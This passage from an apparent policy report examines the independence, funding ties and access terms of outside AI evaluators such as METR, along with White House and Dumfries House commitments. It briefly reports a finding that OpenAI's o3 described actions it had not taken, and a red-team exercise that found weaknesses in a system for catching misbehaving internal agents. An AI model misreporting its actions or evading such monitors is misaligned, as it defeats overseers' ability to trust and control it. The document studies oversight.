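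| Independent review committee | Have a committee at board level review progress reports on the controls | 31 January 2027 |

The White House announced no penalties. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

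The Biden administration's commitments of 2023 had the same weakness. The new accord is easier to check in one respect: outsiders can find out whether a company has named an evaluation partner or formed a committee by a certain date. It is harder to tell whether the partnership is substantive. A company could sign an agreement on 31 December, give the evaluator a few days with a finished model, and still appear to have met the deadline.

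One reason Trump gave for preferring self-policing was that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. METR's August investigation suggests that the difficulty is partly getting the company's permission. Three outsiders learned a good deal in six days once OpenAI gave them the records, and most of what they could not find out was outside the agreed scope.

Judging by the accounts from Duball and Anthropic, the accord covers only part of what the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories had asked for eleven days earlier.

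| Condition in the letter | Counterpart in the accord, as reported |
|---|---|
| Independence, including no ownership by frontier companies and no other significant business | Partnerships with "independent external auditors or evaluators", with no reported test of independence |
| Several evaluators, with freedom to disagree | No reported minimum number |
| Publication, with narrow and temporary redactions | None reported; a board-level committee reviews internal progress reports |
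| Protection from retaliation | None reported |
| Access equal to that of senior risk staff | Broad assessment requirements, with no reported level of access |

The two documents overlap most in calling for independent outsiders. The letter's signatories spelled out what independence required, while the accord apparently lets the companies decide. A company could therefore choose as its partner an evaluator that also sells the company's products, or one that has agreed never to publish.

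The review committee could be useful to evaluators. The letter's signatories wanted evaluators to be able to go directly to the board, and the accord creates a board-level committee that must look at safety controls. But in Duball's account the committee reviews reports from inside the company, so an evaluator who disagreed with those reports would still need a right to tell the committee.

The accord covers some matters that the letter does not. An evaluator can point out that a model is escaping its restrictions, but company staff have to stop it, and they need the tools and authority to do so. If a company has no working controls, even a good evaluator there would mostly be reporting accidents after they happened.

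Non-profits have also continued to write more general texts. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British and American relations, drafted them after a meeting with King Charles III. Under the ten principles, developers will make AI models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control. LaCasse notes that it is unclear how binding the principles are. They resemble the Asilomar principles of 2017 more than the White House accord, though this time companies signed as well as individuals.

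### The arrangements so far

Anthropic gave METR access one project at a time before it started embedding evaluators. On 1 September METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had ten business days with the model and could see its reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

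The new terms are better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic has given them company hardware and a place to work. This arrangement is close to the fifth condition in the letter.

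Anthropic justified the arrangement by saying that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators who see that information can publish a reasoned conclusion without releasing all of it. Anthropic said evaluators should have expertise in testing advanced models and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

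Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It announced the Accenture partnership on the same day the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so its independence is more open to question than METR's. Anthropic is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

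Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which it described as enough for ambitious projects. If the partners spend as much as they expect, a commercial firm could soon have far more staff and computing power for this work than the non-profits that developed it.

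OpenAI's first group of embedded assessors followed in November. The table sets out the terms of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Payment | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk team | METR publishes its results without a company veto | METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of models | Undisclosed |
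| SecureBio at Anthropic | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; SecureBio's general policy is to publish its own statement where suitable | Undisclosed; SecureBio charges developers for some tests | Undisclosed |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard for reporting | At least $1 billion of investment expected from each company; any fees undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| First assessors at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

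The last column matters most for the fourth condition in the letter. A company that can't block a report may still be able to end the arrangement after reading it, and an evaluator who expects this has a reason to soften the next report. METR felt similar pressure in August, when it had only a short engagement to lose. A minimum term would help, as would a promise to publish the reasons for ending an arrangement early.

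Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Each company is therefore working out its own terms with each evaluator.

Shorter visits have continued alongside these arrangements. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for catching misbehaving agents inside the company, and had found several new weaknesses. METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Such a visit suits a narrow technical question, and the company can fix the weaknesses before publication, but outsiders learn much less from it about whether the company follows its framework for the rest of the year.

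### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

On 5 November, METR published its most detailed look inside a developer, examining how much AI was accelerating AI research and development at Anthropic. This matters for safety frameworks because a company whose models help build their successors may pass several thresholds in the time it expected to pass one.

METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and did the work of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 person-days, compared with at most 18 on OpenAI's premises for the Hugging Face investigation. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, employee surveys and data on how staff used AI. METR took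 no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so this was not a full trial of embedding. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose in each period on an index that Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Epoch index combines many benchmarks into a single score.

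| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of doing the analysis, and some other ways give a figure close to no acceleration. METR offered two explanations for why the result is lower when all developers are included. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

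METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. As a rough illustration, if Anthropic is improving at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

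Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Research also involves choosing which questions to pursue and noticing when a result is misleading, and benchmarks measure these abilities poorly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, omitting both this qualification and METR's longer baseline period.

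METR's prior expectations do not seem to explain the finding. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also writes that including internal data on unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These data made it much harder to argue that there had been a single jump with the first Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace, which one could argue from the released models alone.

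If the estimate is right, a safety schedule based on the calendar has become looser without anyone changing it. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months. At 1.9 times the old pace, as much progress happens in six months as used to happen in about eleven.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

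METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the argument relies on hidden material, which is better than a report that doesn't disclose its omissions. They still cannot check that part, however. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

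The lack of a veto therefore protects METR's conclusions more than its evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions might well fit the letter's exceptions for intellectual property or public safety, since details that help competitors build stronger models faster could also increase the danger. But the right to remove "any non-public information" is broader than those exceptions. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all.

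Access to the private evidence did let METR correct one impression the public had. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

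The public statement was technically consistent with the private estimate, but a reader would probably have imagined something much less than double. Only someone who had seen both could have pointed this out.

The difference also affects how to read Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. In its separate review of the August report, METR said only that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". It was still up to Anthropic to decide what to do next.

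## Autumn 2026: the dispute over evaluators' independence

When Dario Amodei named METR in September as an example of the evaluators Anthropic would give access to, critics began to look into METR's donors, staff and friendships. They said that METR and similar groups are funded by people with stakes in AI companies, share staff and family ties with those companies, depend on them for access, and belong to the same intellectual circle. Much of this is true, and the evaluators had published some of it themselves. It is harder to establish whether these ties have changed the evaluators' findings.

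### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Bass (2026) made the boldest accusation about funding in a post on X. Bass claimed that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, and that METR's funders depended on it. Bass concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". The figures are Bass's own, and even if they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and a donor's investment in Anthropic does not mean that Anthropic pays METR.

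In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), someone writing as SE Gyges says that the main funders of Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie but writes that its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

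METR's list of donors doesn't include Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving or RAND, but the list is incomplete, since it ends with thanks to "many others". If the $10 million was part of the roughly $71 million METR raised in the six months to August 2026, it was about a seventh of the total. METR would miss that money but could survive without it. The grant could affect a finding only if someone in the funding chain also cared what METR concluded about Anthropic and METR's staff knew it. Gyges offers no evidence of that.

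METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Barnes, who founded METR, once wrote that it was open to gifts from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* page now rules out any donation made by frontier company employees or at their direction.

Transluce, which chairs the forum that wrote AEF-1, is more exposed. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All the gifts were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control. But Anthropic employees can presumably give more when Anthropic is worth more, so a report that damaged Anthropic could cost Transluce money even if no donor tried to punish it.

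Much more money of this kind may soon be available. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates at up to $37.8 billion. They named no recipients. METR's rule would stop it from taking their money directly, but might not stop it from taking a grant from a foundation that received the money and chose its own grantees.

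Other evaluators charge the developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organisation generally asks for a fair market price, never accepts payment that depends on the result, and refuses other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Readers can then see who paid for what. However, an evaluator may come to rely on regular contracts from one company, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says this risk is greater for small organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better when it announced that it would pay Accenture.

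Developers can also own part of an evaluator. In November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but doesn't bar it from assessing OpenAI. The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September called for evaluators that no frontier company owned, and even a small remaining stake would be hard to reconcile with that.

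These funding patterns extend well beyond METR and Transluce. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and their funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 run by outsiders. The same few philanthropic, corporate and government funders recurred far more often than chance would explain. Some evaluators received money from developers they were helping to assess.

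### Free use of the models

Gyges argues that METR isn't financially independent because it gets free tokens for running companies' models, and tokens are the main product these companies sell. METR used about $400,000 worth of tokens in its six-day investigation at OpenAI alone.

METR openly describes the free tokens as "significant" and says it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes listed free model access among METR's "conflicting incentives" when she was asking for donations. If a company cut off the tokens, METR's general research would become more expensive, whereas an evaluator that used them only to test that company's model would lose only the test.

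Free tokens are still less corrupting than a cheque of the same value, because METR can't pay salaries with them and its staff gain nothing personally from them. But Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, and free tokens create some operational dependence. METR could reduce it by buying the tokens it needs for general research. It could also publish an annual figure for the value of what each company gives it, so that readers could compare the amounts with its budget.

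### Jobs, former employers and families

During METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, a member of its team was discussing a job with the company. Bot Mutiny reports that the person received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A reviewer can catch a slanted paragraph fairly easily but is less likely to notice a question that the original assessor chose not to ask. The team was small, so removing a member would have seriously hampered its work.

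The public knows about the job talks because METR disclosed them, though AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment did not require it to. Bak-Coleman uses the case to criticise that question, which METR could truthfully answer with a no.

Bak-Coleman found two other cases that the question misses. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him with work on evaluations and infrastructure for its *Frontier Risk Report*. The report examined four companies, including OpenAI, but the AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent job there. Neither case is evidence that anyone softened a finding, since a former employee may know where the problems are or may even hold a grudge.

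People can also have continuing obligations to a former employer. Barnes signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a company. She wrote that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions, and that she assumed the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she said that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share criticisms of AI companies honestly outside a small circle, and she put confidentiality agreements first among the causes.

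The family tie that drew most attention concerns the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano had also headed the organisation from which METR emerged. Axios reported his appointment on 9 September, about two weeks after METR published its findings. A METR spokesperson told Axios that he joined the board after the investigation had ended. That statement leaves open when he and OpenAI began to discuss the seat, and whether the investigator knew of any discussions during the investigation.

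Other connections are looser. METR has written that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Holden Karnofsky, who advised METR in its early days and used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR.

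AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. This reply has some merit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the private side of the field as a small number of specialised groups, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Barnes has said that METR must compete with AI companies for staff because the arguments it checks depend on details of how those companies train their models. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked at a frontier developer would exclude many of the people who could follow those arguments.

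But the shortage only justifies hiring these people. It is not a reason for a standard to leave their last job off the disclosure form, since disclosing it doesn't shrink the pool. Nor is it a reason to let someone who is negotiating with a company keep working on that company's assessment, unless the evaluator has nobody else who can do it.

### What an evaluator loses when access ends

Gyges thinks METR's staff know that Anthropic can throw them out. If it did, METR would lose its access to unreleased models and internal records, and probably its free use of Anthropic's models. It would keep its donors, at least for a while. An evaluator that charges for its work would also lose that income, so METR has less to lose because it refuses payment.

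However, METR's reputation now depends partly on access. Donors fund it and researchers join it because it can examine things that others can't, and it would find both harder to attract if several companies expelled it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped its choices about process and redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR warned in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

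Anthropic can limit an inquiry without expelling anyone. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split would have been useful evidence of how seriously the company takes safety. METR disclosed the cancellation, but readers still don't know how Anthropic divided its computing power.

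METR can now publish its conclusions about Anthropic, and the company has no veto. METR had less freedom when it tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. It did those tests under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that the results would affect the decision to release the models. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that nobody should describe the tests as audits.

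Ending the arrangement would also harm Anthropic. It announced METR's access publicly, and it has signed a White House accord that calls for outside evaluation. Expelling METR after a critical report would look like an admission of fault. That deterrent protects METR best when the public is paying attention and Anthropic has no ready substitute. With SecureBio and Accenture already working with Anthropic, the company could let METR's role shrink and still say that it had independent evaluators.

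Gyges raises two further objections that concern power more than independence. METR had about 35 employees in September, while Anthropic had thousands, and METR has no authority over Anthropic. Both points would hold even if METR had no ties to the industry. They are good reasons to doubt Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, but no reason to think METR's published findings are wrong.

### The charge of a shared outlook

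Many of the people involved have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose* describes a loop in which the movement sent people into AI companies, some of those companies became very valuable, and the employees' new wealth now supports the groups that oversee the companies. Transluce's accounts closely match the last step. METR bans donations from these employees, which breaks the loop, at least for direct gifts.

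Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) maps similar connections among the twelve organisations that now belong to the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded charities that then set up the groups inspecting those companies. He accepts that some members, such as CDT, are exceptions.

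People who share an outlook are likely to ask similar questions. METR says its mission is to warn the world about dangers from advanced AI, and its staff study whether developers might lose control of their systems. However well they do this work, they may give less attention to job losses or discrimination, which other people consider more urgent. The open letter calls for several evaluators with different expertise, but this would help only if the evaluators also came from different backgrounds, because groups with the same donors and friends might all overlook the same problem.

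The community isn't unanimous, though. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* comes from a member who fears extinction from superintelligence. It calls evaluations the community's flagship project and argues that they ended up helping AI companies. Bass makes nearly the opposite complaint, that evaluators and their allies exaggerate the danger and so generate hype for Anthropic's models. Bass can call it marketing if METR reports that a model is dangerous, and the other critic can call it reassurance for the company if METR reports that the risk is low, so a charge of bias can't be tested until it specifies a direction.

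Evaluators from outside the movement have ties of their own. Curi mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients and has a commercial interest in keeping them. A contractor may well notice omissions that safety researchers miss. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations measure performance and leave out matters such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Curi also mentions Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, but those laboratories would be reviewing their competitors.

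### One invented evaluator under four sets of rules

Medicine and accounting have dealt with conflicts of interest for much longer than the AI field has. To compare their rules with those of AI evaluators, take an invented case in which a researcher called Mara works for a non-profit that is assessing a developer called Northgate.

Mara left Northgate 14 months ago and has sold her shares. Northgate has just offered her a job, and her sister is its chief financial officer. Mara also works one day a week for a rival developer. A third of the non-profit's income comes from a foundation whose founder owns a large stake in Northgate. The non-profit uses $400,000 of free credits from Northgate, which can end the arrangement at any time.

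The table applies AEF-1, METR's conflict policy, the disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and the American independence rules for auditors of listed companies. "Miss" in the AEF-1 column means no specific checklist question covers the tie.

| Tie | AEF-1 | METR's policy | Medical journals | US auditor rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked at Northgate until 14 months ago | Miss | Disclose if it would materially reduce trust | Disclose, because the form covers 36 months | Bar her from auditing any period when she worked there |
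| Has a job offer from Northgate | Miss | Disclose, judging by the November assessment | Disclose if she considers it relevant | Bar until she has turned the offer down |
| Sister is Northgate's finance chief | Miss | Disclose if it would materially reduce trust | Disclose if she considers it relevant | Bar |
| Works part-time for a rival | Disclose | Disclose if it would materially reduce trust | Disclose | No specific bar |
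| Donor owns a stake in Northgate | Miss | Miss, because the test concerns staff | Disclose the donor but miss the stake | No specific rule for donors |
| Free credits from Northgate | Disclose under the general duty | Disclose | Disclose | Allow payment, but not if it depends on the findings |
| Northgate can end access | Miss | Disclose, judging by the November assessment | Miss | Allow dismissal, but require disclosure of disagreements |

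AEF-1 does worst in this comparison, but the table somewhat understates its requirements. Besides answering the checklist's specific questions, evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest and have their own conflict policy. A conscientious evaluator would report Mara's sister and the job offer under that general duty, but a less conscientious one could leave both out and still answer every specific question truthfully. The gaps are a weakness because the questions are meant to spare readers from having to trust the evaluator's judgement.

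Other fields closed some of these gaps long ago. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology also count ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion. Someone with such a tie may join the debate on a guideline but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Under that rule, Mara could explain Northgate's systems to her colleagues, but someone else would have to decide the rating. Almost all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and roughly a third are to its authors' own work, so AEF-1 seems to have drawn little on other fields' experience.

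METR's policy relies on one broad test. Staff write down the details of a potential conflict and ask whether, if METR published them in full, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This can catch ties that a checklist would miss, including friendships. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and to disclosing the ones that remain. But METR's own staff have to judge how an outsider would react, and people who have worked among AI researchers for years may underestimate how odd it looks to a stranger that an investigator's husband is joining the board. The test also applies only to the staff who do the assessment, so it doesn't cover a donor's shares.

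The medical form relies mainly on disclosure. Mara could publish her assessment of Northgate in a journal if she disclosed her ties, though the editors might then decline it or ask for changes. The same committee's guidance covers conflicts created by personal relationships and intellectual beliefs as well as by money. The provision on beliefs comes closest to the charge of a shared outlook, but few authors would think to declare a belief that everyone they know shares.

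Auditor rules are stricter than METR's about personal ties and more relaxed about money. The company pays its auditor, an arrangement METR would refuse. But an auditor with a job offer from the client has to leave the engagement, and one whose sister runs the client's finances can't take part. Auditors must also meet a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think them capable of impartial judgement. Gyges says METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under rules like these. Anyone still negotiating a job there would probably have to withdraw. It is less clear whether old friends and former housemates would, since the specific bans don't mention them but the general test might exclude them.

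The rule on dismissing auditors may be the most useful one for embedded evaluators. A listed American company that dismisses its auditor has to find another and publicly report any recent disagreement with the old one, whereas Northgate could end Mara's access without telling anyone why.

### Ties, bias and trust

Critics often treat three claims as one: that evaluators have ties to AI companies, that the ties bias their findings, and that the ties make people trust them less. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) distinguishes between them. It defines a conflict as a situation with the potential to compromise a researcher's judgement, so a researcher can have one without having done anything wrong. It also asks staff to deal with both real and perceived conflicts.

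The evidence of ties is very good, and much of it comes from the evaluators themselves. Transluce published the share of its revenue that came from Anthropic employees, and METR disclosed the job talks and the free tokens. Ties known only from critics' research are less certain. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build his map of the connections and asks readers to report mistakes, and Gyges could only infer the purpose of the RAND grant.

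Evidence of bias is much weaker. METR has repeatedly published findings that were awkward for the companies it depends on. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR issued an updated review but kept the first one public and explained how the two differed. METR (2026) told readers to rely on the original review because it described the report as Anthropic had first written it.

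METR's November findings about Anthropic's early warning threshold and the pace of its research can't have been welcome either. METR also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents, and Transluce found that OpenAI's o3 described actions it hadn't taken. Transluce's finding is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because Transluce gets far more of its money from Anthropic employees than from OpenAI employees.

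These findings rule out the charge that the evaluators publish whatever the companies want, but they don't rule out a milder bias. In both of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticised the argument but agreed that the risk was low. METR may have been right both times, but a reviewer who wanted to seem tough without endangering the relationship would write much the same thing, so the reviews alone can't show whether METR was biased. METR's admissions about future access are direct evidence of pressure on the process, though not of a false conclusion.

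Medical researchers have a better way to look for bias, which is to sort hundreds of drug trials by who paid for them and compare the results. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, did this and found that studies sponsored by manufacturers more often reached conclusions favourable to the product. Nobody has published a comparable analysis for AI. The 166 or so outside evaluations in the system cards cover different models and dangers, so comparing them by funder would reveal little about bias. A fairer test would be to give several evaluators with different funding the same model and the same access, and have them submit their conclusions before seeing each other's.

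Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Bass wants a congressional investigation. Huo (2026) reported for NPR on the evaluators' growing role in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the summary noted that there were many questions about their independence. This evidence concerns officials, executives and commentators, and doesn't establish what the wider public thinks. Most people have probably never heard of METR.

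Lost trust can do harm even when the findings are sound, because officials may dismiss an accurate warning if the investigator's husband sits on a board. Disclosure makes this worse in the short run by giving critics material. Transluce would have faced less criticism that autumn if it had not disclosed its donors' employers. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. The firm could establish which ties exist and whether METR followed its own policy, and it would be outside the evaluators' social circle.

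## Autumn 2026: who should authorise and pay private rule-setters

An evaluator with no ties to the AI industry may still have no right to decide how much danger the public should accept. Independence keeps others from skewing an institute's findings, but legitimacy depends on whether the institute is entitled to make a decision that other people have to live with. In 2023, METR suggested a threshold for how much a model could help a would-be terrorist with biological weapons before the developer had to act, though no voter or legislature had asked METR to make that choice.

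Suppose an unbiased institute estimates that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths. It also estimates that the model would save 500 lives by speeding up medical research. If only the expected number of lives matters, the company should release it. But someone could reasonably give extra weight to very large disasters, or object that the people who might die never agreed to the risk and may not get the medicine. More accurate estimates would not settle that disagreement.

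An institute's lack of a mandate is no reason to let a developer set its own threshold, since the developer may profit from a lenient one. The lack of a mandate matters little while the institute only gives advice, but it matters more once a regulator copies the institute's draft or a company needs the institute's approval to train a larger model.

### Three grounds for authority

Expertise is the most obvious ground for letting private bodies set rules. SecureBio's staff know which steps in a virology experiment are hard, and most legislators don't. People accept an engineer's judgement about a bridge for similar reasons. But expertise helps people estimate how likely a harm is and work out how to reduce it, and is much less help in deciding how much of it is tolerable. Simeon Campos, for example, asked METR why its threshold referred to most life sciences graduates and not a tenth of them.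 A virologist could estimate how many more people would be able to make a weapon under each rule, but has no special authority to decide which level of risk is acceptable.

On another view, based on fair participation, a rule is legitimate if the people who will live under it, or their representatives, had a real chance to shape it. This doesn't require a state and can work across borders, which is useful because an engineered virus would spread across them too. But somebody has to decide whom to invite, and the people invited often don't answer to those they are supposed to represent. Large companies can also send paid staff to every meeting, which a small charity can't afford. Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI even though board seats there were divided equally.

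A government can also delegate rule-setting. An elected legislature tells a private body which questions to decide, and can take the power back if it dislikes the results. American securities regulators, for instance, recognise accounting standards that a private board writes. Delegation is the best answer to the question of who gave the institute the right to set rules. The danger is that a government will hand over power in a way the public can't inspect.

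In August, before the White House accord, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the secrecy of the Trump administration's framework for evaluating frontier models. It said the government would not disclose which companies the framework covered, what criteria the evaluations used, or who its "trusted partners" were, so outside scholars could not check the process. A secret delegation may be lawful, but voters can hardly hold a government responsible for choices they don't know about. Even a public delegation gives the body that receives it no mandate from people in other countries, who would share the risk.

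### The Dumfries House Principles

On 17 September 2026 King Charles III hosted a meeting of AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* had reported that he would invite about 30 industry figures and that, according to a royal official, he would not offer his own views. But *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he urged the participants to keep AI under human control. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity, organised the meeting, then held confidential talks with the participants and published ten principles on 4 December.

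The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, as well as from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy. It doesn't name any of the civil society groups. The King's Foundation, which runs Dumfries House, also says that civil society and government were represented in September but doesn't name the organisations (D'Cruz, 2026, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*). Readers therefore can't tell whether any of the civil society groups present opposed the companies on something important.

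#### What the text asks

*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, lists all ten headings. Two use "must": AI must serve people and the environment, and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". Five use "should": power over AI should not go unaccountable, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it "can and should" expand fulfilling work and improve education for the young and disadvantaged.

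The other three headings are statements. One extends the principles to the physical world, and another calls prudence at the frontier common sense. The first heading describes AI as "an essential engine of human progress". An AI company would readily endorse that before any discussion began, but someone who wanted to stop frontier development would struggle to accept it.

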